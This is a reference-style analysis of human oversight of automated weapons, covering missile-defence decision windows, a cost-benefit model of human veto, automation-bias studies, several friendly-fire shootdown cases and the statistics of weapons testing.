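With some weapons, human review adds almost no delay. A laser has to hold its beam on one drone for several seconds before it can turn to the next, and the operator can check the next target during that time. If checking a target takes no longer than burning through one, review delays only the first shot.

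### Long-range missiles while their engines burn

A long-range missile is brightest while its engines are burning, and it usually has not released any decoys by then. Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* that these advantages have interested American planners for decades. But American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, so a global defence would need interceptors already in orbit nearby.

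Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, says a missile typically burns for 170 seconds, but one from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150. The defence probably could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after the burn begins. Determining whether the rocket was a long-range missile on an attack trajectory would usually take another 30 seconds or more. Lamb estimates that, with 30 seconds for assessment, defending the continental United States against a single missile would take 4,000 orbiting interceptors.

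More time for assessment leaves less time for the interceptor to fly, so each interceptor covers a smaller area. If that area grows with the square of the flight time, Lamb's figure gives a rough estimate of how many interceptors are needed for each delay. The lower number in each range is for a 170-second burn and the higher number is for a 150-second burn, except in the top row, where the order is reversed.

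| Time for assessment | Time left for the interceptor to fly | Interceptors needed per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 105–125 seconds | about 2,000–2,300 |
| 30 seconds | 75–95 seconds | 4,000 |
| 60 seconds | 45–65 seconds | about 8,500–11,000 |

By this estimate, allowing an extra half-minute for the decision would require at least 4,500 more interceptors for every missile in the attack. It would also be hard to tell how much of that half-minute a person would have for deciding. The sensors need much of the first 30 seconds to establish where the rocket is going, and until then an officer has little to judge. Wright adds that an attacker could launch cheap decoy boosters that the defence could not tell from real missiles before it had to commit its interceptors.

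The attacker can also shorten the window. The American Physical Society's *APS BMD Report Technical Supplement* (2025) models North Korea's older liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 as burning for 289 seconds and its newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for 170. Wright cites Defense Department studies of boosters that would burn out in less than a minute. Such a booster would burn out before a 30-second assessment was over.

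Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is to include interceptors of this kind. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from an industry briefing that featured an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the system's command and control must be fully autonomous. In September 2026, however, the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with increasing automation as the threat accelerates.

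Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the shift. They recommend rules that people write in advance and rehearse, and point to Israel's Home Front Command, whose radar can set off a public warning in seconds without human involvement. But a false siren does much less harm than an interceptor fired at another country's space launch. Guetlein's arrangement is also vulnerable to a surprise attack, which would come while the system was still in its peacetime setting, waiting for a person who would have almost no time to decide.

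### When a pause is worth its cost

Even where a window exists, using it can do more harm than good. The following model is this reference's own. It compares a weapon that fires at once with one that waits for a person who can veto the shot. Human review does less harm on average when:

**p·d·W > (1 − p)·(Δ + f)·L**

The left side is the harm that review prevents, where *p* is the chance that the target is wrong, *d* is the chance that the person notices the error, and *W* is the harm from a wrong attack. The right side is the harm that review causes, where *Δ* is the added chance that a real threat gets through because of the delay, *f* is the chance that the person mistakenly vetoes an attack on a real threat, and *L* is the loss if the threat gets through.

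If 2% of targets are wrong, the person notices half of the errors, and a wrong attack is as bad as a successful enemy attack, review is worthwhile only if *Δ* + *f* is below about 1%. The table keeps *d* at 50% and varies the other two quantities.

| Situation | Chance target is wrong (*p*) | Cost of wrong attack (*W*) | Review pays if *Δ* + *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | Equal to *L* | 1% |
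| Gun on the open sea, under attack | 0.5% | One-fifth of *L* | 0.05% |
| Costlier mistakes only | 2% | Three times *L* | 3% |
| More frequent mistakes only | 20% | Equal to *L* | 12.5% |
| Gun near a busy airport | 20% | Three times *L* | 37.5% |

On the open sea, the most likely mistake is shooting at debris or a drone. Near an airport, harmless aircraft are common, and an airliner may carry more people than the missile would kill. For the same gun, the acceptable added risk from review is therefore about 750 times as high near the airport as at sea.

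Suppose a full burst from Phalanx has an 80% chance of stopping a missile and every second of fire counts equally. By the earlier arithmetic, a half-second pause at effective range then raises the chance of a missile getting through by about 3.5 percentage points for the slow missile and about 14 for the fast one. Both increases are far above the limit for the open-sea case. They are below the airport threshold, but the pause still isn't justified there, because nobody is likely to spot half of the errors in half a second. If a pause is too short for a person to make a judgment, *d* is close to zero and the pause only gives the missile more time.

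Reviewing the target earlier, while it is still out of range, can reduce *Δ* to nearly zero. Mistaken vetoes then become the main source of harm. In the open-sea case, a person who wrongly vetoed more than about one real missile in 2,000 would still do more harm than good.

The model assumes that *p* is known, but a crew can be badly wrong about it. Aboard the Yūgiri in 1996, the gun's ordinary error rate was irrelevant because a friendly plane was towing the target through the gun's field of fire. The value of *d* may be well below 50% when a person supervises a machine that is usually right. The model also counts only average harm, so someone who thinks a person should answer for each killing may want human review even where the inequality fails.

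### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for a necessary mission if they notified Congress. Time-critical defensive systems, such as Trophy and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, would be exempt. By default, the rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles when time is not critical.

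The figure of five seconds comes from research on human judgment. It lies between the three seconds people need to form a minimal picture and the seven at which the gains from more time start to level off. For an upper limit, the group cites a combat-identification study in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. This is weak support for a limit on waiting, because the study concerned old information on a display. An operator who waits ten seconds in front of a current display may see more than at the start.

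The group also relies on the 2003 loss of the British Tornado, in which the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to decide. It concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the accident. The proposal's exemption for intercepting incoming munitions raises a further problem. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, so as far as anyone at the console could tell, the exemption applied. Any exemption that depends on the type of target has this weakness when the machine identifies the type.

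Critics object that an enemy without such a rule would act first. The group acknowledges this risk but replies that American systems already cope with other delays, such as slow data links, and that even some fast air-defence systems give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues more broadly against relying on a person during fast engagements, because an operator who must approve each shot will be too slow and one who can only veto will often be too late. It recommends that militaries focus on the limits people set before activation, an approach it calls "human-starts-the-loop". But it also says that a person must approve attacks when operators have minutes or hours to decide, so it disagrees with the proposal less than it first appears to.

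The two positions conflict over weapons that search for targets beyond radio contact. An operator with no link to a Harpy cannot spend five seconds reviewing its target. Unless exempt, such a weapon would need a waiver every time, or its owner would have to add a link that an enemy could jam. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself accepts that lost communications are the strongest military argument for autonomy.

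Critics could also object that five seconds is too short. In the group's own evidence, understanding was still improving at seven seconds, and the group describes five as a minimum that commanders could raise. A loitering munition with hours of fuel could usually wait a minute for a decision with little loss, while a gun facing a fast missile cannot wait even one second. No single number suits both weapons, and the exemption covers only the gun.

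An operator can also wait five seconds without thinking about the target. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should ask how far people control the whole process instead of where a person sits in relation to a decision. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) article suggests designing the controls to make people think, for example by requiring operators to check other sources for civilians near the target before they can approve an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that time is not enough without training and a well-designed display. Its better argument for the rule is that a legal minimum would require a commander who wanted to remove the human decision to justify doing so, whereas today someone who wants to keep it may have to justify the delay.

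The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 17 July 2026, relies on checks rather than a set decision time. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Such a check could easily take minutes. That delay is workable for a drone searching for vehicles but impossible for a ship under missile attack, and the bill exempts missile defence.

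## Why supervisors miss the machine's errors

A second source to check against and a longer decision window help only if the person at the console uses them. In several shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft, the crew had time to question the target, and information that would have cleared it was available nearby. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, explains part of this. It cannot explain all of it, because one crew shot down an airliner while the crew's own instruments were giving correct readings.

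### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to do the parts they could not automate and watch the rest. Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The skills needed to take over also fade from lack of use, and an operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Operators of the best automated systems therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. If the computer got the job because it decides faster than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

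Hawley found all of this in Patriot crews. After the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley is more modest and says his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not when or how often.

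People can miss most of an automated system's failures when they supervise it alongside other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while software watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. Those who worked with the consistent software had learned to attend to their other tasks, which was a reasonable use of their time while the software worked.

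People also follow a machine even when better evidence is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave half of a group of students a computer aid for a simulated flying task. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed 3%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

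Weapon crews have even less reason to expect errors, because they see so few. Suppose one engagement in 500 is a mistake and an operator takes part in 20 over a career. The chance that the operator never sees a mistake is 0.998²⁰, or about 96%, so nearly all operators would learn from experience to expect no errors.

Checking also takes time, so operators do it selectively. The share of errors they catch depends on how often they check and on how good each check is:

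**d = c × k**

The share of errors that an operator catches is *c* × *k*, where *c* is the share of targets the operator really examines and *k* is the chance that an examination exposes an error. An operator who examines one target in five and spots 90% of the errors among those catches only 18% of all errors. Spotting every error in the examined targets would raise this to 20%, while examining twice as many targets would raise it to 36%. The earlier starting case for human review assumed that people caught half of the errors, which put the limit on the added risk at about 1%. If they catch 18%, the limit falls to under 0.4%.

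### A British Tornado, March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

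The missing IFF reply must have looked like confirmation that the track was a hostile missile, but it added very little, because Patriot's software already counted the lack of a reply as one of its reasons for classifying a track that way. A crew that saw only the resulting symbol, and not the reasons behind it, would have taken the symbol and the missing reply as independent evidence.

The reply was missing for two reasons. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not query the simpler, unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft in Iraq used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made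 the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew's best option was to wait. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, without focusing on how to identify false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed too risky to people who believed a missile was aimed at them.

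American and British investigators gave different weight to the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder's failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but it also listed Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, the firing doctrine, the training, the battery's isolation and the route planning. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders fail in wartime, and a defence that shoots down any friendly aircraft with a broken one will do so again.

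The inquiry's figure of one minute also weakens the common view that the crew had too little time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed the five-second minimum, says the operator had under ten seconds. The British investigators had witness statements from both countries, so their figure is probably more accurate. If so, the crew had 12 times the proposed minimum but no reason to doubt the screen.

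It is not entirely clear which mode Patriot was in. Hawley attributes the shootdown to reliance on automatic mode, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. Whether the crew approved the shot or let it happen, they accepted the system's classification.

### An American F/A-18, April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

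On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, it found a US Navy F/A-18, and the collision killed the pilot.

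This was a mode error, in which an action that is harmless in one setting has a different effect in another. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The commanders' safeguard had made this mistake easier to make, because the last human step before a launch was now an order that sounded like preparation.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement after launch, when enough evidence was available. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew it was engaging a fighter, since its screen showed the track as a missile. Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, but the director would have had to notice an unintended launch, work out its cause and doubt the track during the interceptor's short flight.

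### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's computer tapes, which showed that the Aegis radar had tracked the plane correctly throughout.

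| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:43 | Vincennes and another US warship open fire on Iranian gunboats |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian military also uses |
| About 06:50 | The captain hears of a possible air threat; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:53:45 | The plane is about 15 nautical miles away; altitude reports to the captain have been correct so far |
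| 06:54:05 | The captain orders the ship to fire |

The misidentification began with an IFF (identification friend or foe) reading. An operator queried the contact with a separate handset and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The handset picked up replies from a fixed distance, which the operator had set to the airport and had to move by hand to follow the plane. Unusual radio conditions that day probably carried the reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, and the ship's main system received only the airliner's civilian code. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but it remained labeled as an F-14.

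Shortly after 06:53:45, a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending toward the ship, although it was climbing and his own console showed this. Three others in the room also believed it was descending, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later explained that he trusted the people he worked with, and that data "doesn't mean anything" to him by comparison. Two missiles hit the airliner as it climbed past 13,500 feet.

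The Navy brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of a story may perceive new information as fitting it. This crew had several reasons to expect a hostile aircraft: an intelligence warning about the 4 July weekend, recent F-14 flights from the same airport, and a battle with gunboats already under way. American ships in the Gulf had also issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. Those figures would make any challenged aircraft seem military, but they are weak evidence of how likely a plane leaving that airport was to be a fighter, because they leave out all the airliners that no ship saw a need to challenge.

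A later explanation attributes more of the error to the software. During the engagement, Aegis changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for a distant American plane that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data for the American plane instead of the airliner. This would explain better than stress alone why several people believed the same false report. But the official investigators never reconciled the reports with the tapes, and the petty officer's console should still have shown the airliner climbing.

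The captain could have asked someone to read out the altitude again, looked at it himself, or waited a little longer, as he had when his adviser proposed firing at 20 miles. But the large screens at the front of the room did not show altitude, and he was using his screen to follow the gunboats while also directing two other warships. By the time he turned to the plane, he had less than a minute to decide.

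Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an attacker could have struck from the plane's real altitude and the other warning signs would have remained. Crowe concluded that the captain had acted properly and that Iran bore the main responsibility. The defence secretary withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the adviser. The tapes deserve more weight than these conclusions, because the military was judging its own officers, with a strong diplomatic interest in the answer.

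### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets over the Red Sea. Gettysburg was the air-defence ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21 December (GMT), the carrier's jets had struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, was down for about three hours that evening, and people on Gettysburg then came to believe, wrongly, that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that as the last jets approached, the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, and both the ship's IFF system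 and the radar on the group's early-warning plane were malfunctioning. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The first destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed another by about 100 feet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy's findings concern the captain's decision to shoot, so the engagement was not automatic.

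The strike group's lawyer was the first in the group to notice a problem, after seeing symbols for friendly aircraft on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Investigators also found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The two shots came only about a minute apart, which left little time to do so. It was more reasonable to expect an order during the next four minutes, when a third jet was still in danger.

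TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working. When that system is broken, a missing reply is very little evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose that nine in ten approaching contacts are friendly aircraft and the rest are hostile missiles, which never reply. If the equipment works and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a contact that doesn't reply has about an 85% chance of being hostile. If the equipment is broken and no contact replies, the chance is only 10%.

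| State of the IFF equipment | Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 85% |
| Faulty | 50% | 18% |

These invented numbers show how a crew that sees the same screen in both rows could reason correctly from what it believes and still be badly wrong.

Navy investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted by Task & Purpose.

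Equipment still deserves a large share of the blame. The Aviationist lists the faulty IFF system and reports that the Navy later spent $55 million correcting Aegis problems, although the same article says that no mechanical failures contributed. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond this cruiser. The crew also had little practice with the carrier. A planned ten-day group exercise had been cut to two days, and the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

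### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Friendly fire also brought down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, but the public evidence does not yet support conclusions about automation. All six crew members survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If they are right, a pilot fired, and the case has little to do with supervising an automatic defence.

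On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The F-16's pilot ejected safely. Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting", the phrase the Pentagon now uses in place of "friendly fire", and Toropin reports that a full investigation was still under way two days later. No public information yet shows what the crew that fired saw on its displays.

### Who trusts the machine too much

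People's trust in machines varies with their experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task of identifying aircraft. Participants received advice described as coming from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's stated competence also affected the answers.

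The finding is useful for deciding whom to train, because it suggests that a brief introduction to an AI system could make an operator worse at supervising it than no introduction at all. It is weaker evidence about weapon crews, because the participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire. They had not spent hours on a monotonous watch and did not face an incoming missile. A Patriot operator also has a commander, a training record and a doctrine that encourage trust in the system, and these may matter more than general knowledge of AI.

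The cockpit experiments also used students rather than soldiers, but their task was closer to watching a system for rare failures, and their results resemble the Patriot findings. The shootdowns show what real crews do, but inquiries examine the engagements that went wrong. Crews who correctly held fire at a false track leave much less of a record.

### More control, or less?

These accidents can be read as evidence that people must have more control over each engagement or, conversely, that people are often the weaker part of the system and a well-designed machine should replace their judgement. It helps to ask how either change would have affected the outcome in each case.

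| Shootdown | If people had more control | If the machine had decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Delay would probably have saved it | It would have fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A separate approval for the shot might have prevented it | It did fire |
| Iran Air 655 | People already had control | Depends on the rule |
| Gettysburg | People already had control | Depends on the rule; the IFF fault would remain |

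The Vincennes incident is the strongest example in the machine's favour. An automatic rule like the hypothetical Aegis one described earlier would not have triggered, because the airliner, above 4,000 metres and flying at 383 knots, was much too high and too slow. But that rule is meant for sea-skimming missiles. A rule meant to stop an attacking F-14 would have had to allow firing at aircraft flying high and at moderate speed, and it might have covered the airliner too. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never supposed to identify an aircraft's type. Its speed and altitude data were correct but did not show who was on board.

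The Patriot accidents favour more human control, in the form of independent information for the crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already choose whether to fire, so another control over firing would not have helped. They needed a source of information that did not depend on Patriot's classification, such as a working link to headquarters. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official arrangement. He also doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this work would involve.

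Hawley thinks that today's systems still need human help in ambiguous cases, which is the help people give badly. He calls this the "dangerous middle ground". He accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who trust the machine too little could also lose the battle. His position fits the cases better than a blanket rule for or against human control. A person adds protection when they have information the machine lacks and time to use it. When they have neither, the main effect of requiring their approval is that someone can be blamed for errors.

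### Training crews to expect errors

Hawley criticises the Army's training before 2003 for being too short and for rewarding rote drills. He recommends long practice with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything, and the study found that such training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice. The study was small and did not show how long the benefit lasts.

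Planting errors in drills can at least make up for operators' lack of experience with them. If instructors put a false track into one drill in ten, an operator has about an 88% chance of meeting at least one in 20 drills. In the earlier example, an operator had a 4% chance of seeing one in a career of real engagements. But crews who expect errors in a tenth of all cases may hesitate over real missiles, so instructors also have to teach how rare errors are in real engagements.

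Patriot's record is less encouraging. After 2003, the Army added the accident scenarios to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blamed this partly on training, which had not become much longer, and partly on personnel practices that moved people on before they became proficient. The Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg shootdown, but that count doesn't measure whether crews now catch more errors.

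Hawley also recommends learning from organisations that stay wary of failure, such as aircraft carrier deck crews. That wariness is hard to sustain, even on a carrier. In spring 2025, the Truman lost two jets within nine days. Investigators found poor communication in the first accident, when a jet rolled out of the hangar bay, and inadequate maintenance in the second, when the arresting gear failed.

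### Displays that show the evidence

Crowe recommended that the Navy redesign the Aegis displays to separate crucial information from the rest, and that it consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Crews could then have seen the climb without looking at a second console. This is a simple fix for that particular error, and it works even for someone who doesn't suspect a mistake.

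The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to see why the computer had chosen its label. A better display might have listed the flight path and the missing IFF reply as the reasons, and noted that a reply could be missing because of a fault or unloaded codes. On Gettysburg, the most useful display would have been a plain warning that IFF was unreliable. The RAF's reviewer similarly recommended changing the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure sets off a cockpit warning. Such a warning is probably more valuable than a longer explanation of each target, because it corrects a false belief that affects every target.

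Explanations of an AI's advice have a mixed record in experiments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people engage with the problem reduced their acceptance of bad advice more than simple explanations did. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and another made them wait for it. None of the designs eliminated over-reliance, and people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A military that chooses displays by asking operators what they like could therefore choose the wrong one. Air defence also differs greatly from choosing ingredients, and a crew may have no time to form its own view before seeing the AI's suggestion.

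### Slower settings

Putting Patriot's launchers on standby made the system slower to fire, but the second aircraft was still lost under that setting. A pause between the computer's decision and the launch was not necessarily a bad idea, but nobody had to review the target during it, and the step that ended it looked like routine preparation. It would have been safer to take the batteries out of automatic mode, or to require a command that could mean only "fire at this track".

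After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war, but this was a poor test of slower control because no more ballistic missiles arrived. Hawley thought that getting permission would often have taken too long against one. A better arrangement might allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require a slower process for anything that could be an aircraft. But the system classified the false track in April 2003 as a ballistic missile, so this arrangement would have the same weakness as the exemption in the five-second proposal unless the classification relied on more than the system's own label.

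### Fewer tasks for each person

The cockpit experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is the clearest evidence for reducing supervisors' workload, because people who only watched the gauges caught nearly every failure. The Vincennes case also supports this. The ship's air-defence adviser was also its main radio talker, and Crowe endorsed a recommendation to remove that job from the position. But a person watching a single quiet display will reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, so supervisors have to take turns. Changing shifts is also risky, as the shift change on Gettysburg showed.

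There is less evidence that adding people reduces these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), found that a second crew member did not reduce them. On Vincennes four people shared the false belief about altitude, and on Gettysburg a whole watch team accepted the missile label. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a "lack of forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates not challenging a mistake firmly enough.

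A second person is more useful with a separate source of information and a specific duty to disagree. Crowe wanted a named officer to confirm or reject any important report, such as a change in altitude, that reached the captain shortly before firing. On the Vincennes, that officer would only have had to glance at the altitude reading. The same check would not have helped the Tornado, because everything on the firing crew's console supported the same wrong conclusion.

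## What testing can and cannot show

If the Army had flown enough friendly jets with failed transponders toward a Patriot battery before the war, someone would probably have seen the false missile symbol, and that might have saved the Tornado. But testers can only try situations they think of, and they can never try them all.

### From requirements to retesting

Testing begins with requirements that describe what the weapon must do in terms testers can check. A requirement to avoid harmless aircraft, for example, needs a measurable limit, such as firing on fewer than one harmless aircraft in 10,000. In the American process that Hall described in 2017, the sponsor also had to judge at this stage whether the weapon's dangers were too great for its benefit.

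Engineers then verify and validate the software. Verification checks that the program meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does the job people want done. A gun that correctly ignores everything below its minimum speed passes verification, but it fails validation if real missiles sometimes fly slower. With hand-written rules, engineers can focus their tests where errors are most likely, such as at speeds just above and below the limit.

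The next stage is simulation, in which a computer generates artificial radar readings and the weapon's software responds to them. Engineers can also connect the weapon's real computer to the simulator, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This exposes faults that would not appear on an office computer, such as a command that arrives half a second late. It cannot reveal a fault in the antenna if the simulator's signals bypass the antenna.

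Live firings test the whole weapon against a real object, often a drone that flies like a missile. The Pentagon uses "live fire testing" more narrowly, for tests of how much damage a system can take and inflict. In operational trials, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. These trials can take years. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that test phases for the Ford class of aircraft carriers began in July 2014 and that operational testing may not end until fiscal year 2027.

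Testers then have to repeat some of this work whenever the weapon changes, or the place where people use it.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests to give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what the weapon does, so a test with the same few decoys every time would not meet this standard for long.

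Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks, and confirm that its operators can understand the controls. If the weapon uses AI, they must show that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. These rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, however the military buys it.

After the first operational trials, any change to the weapon requires new tests to confirm that the change has not weakened a critical safety feature. Testers have to identify any new operating state (a combination of settings and conditions) and find out how the weapon behaves in it. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new trial of the whole system. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, with Patriot in automatic mode and its launchers on standby, shows why such testing is needed.

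The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It calls for reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Senior officials also review some autonomous weapons before development and fielding. Some flexibility on the rate is sensible, because errors are more tolerable from a gun on the open sea than from one near an airport. But unless somebody chooses a number for each weapon, its testers have no clear pass mark.

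### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that:

**p < 3/n**

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
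| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 trials shows only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

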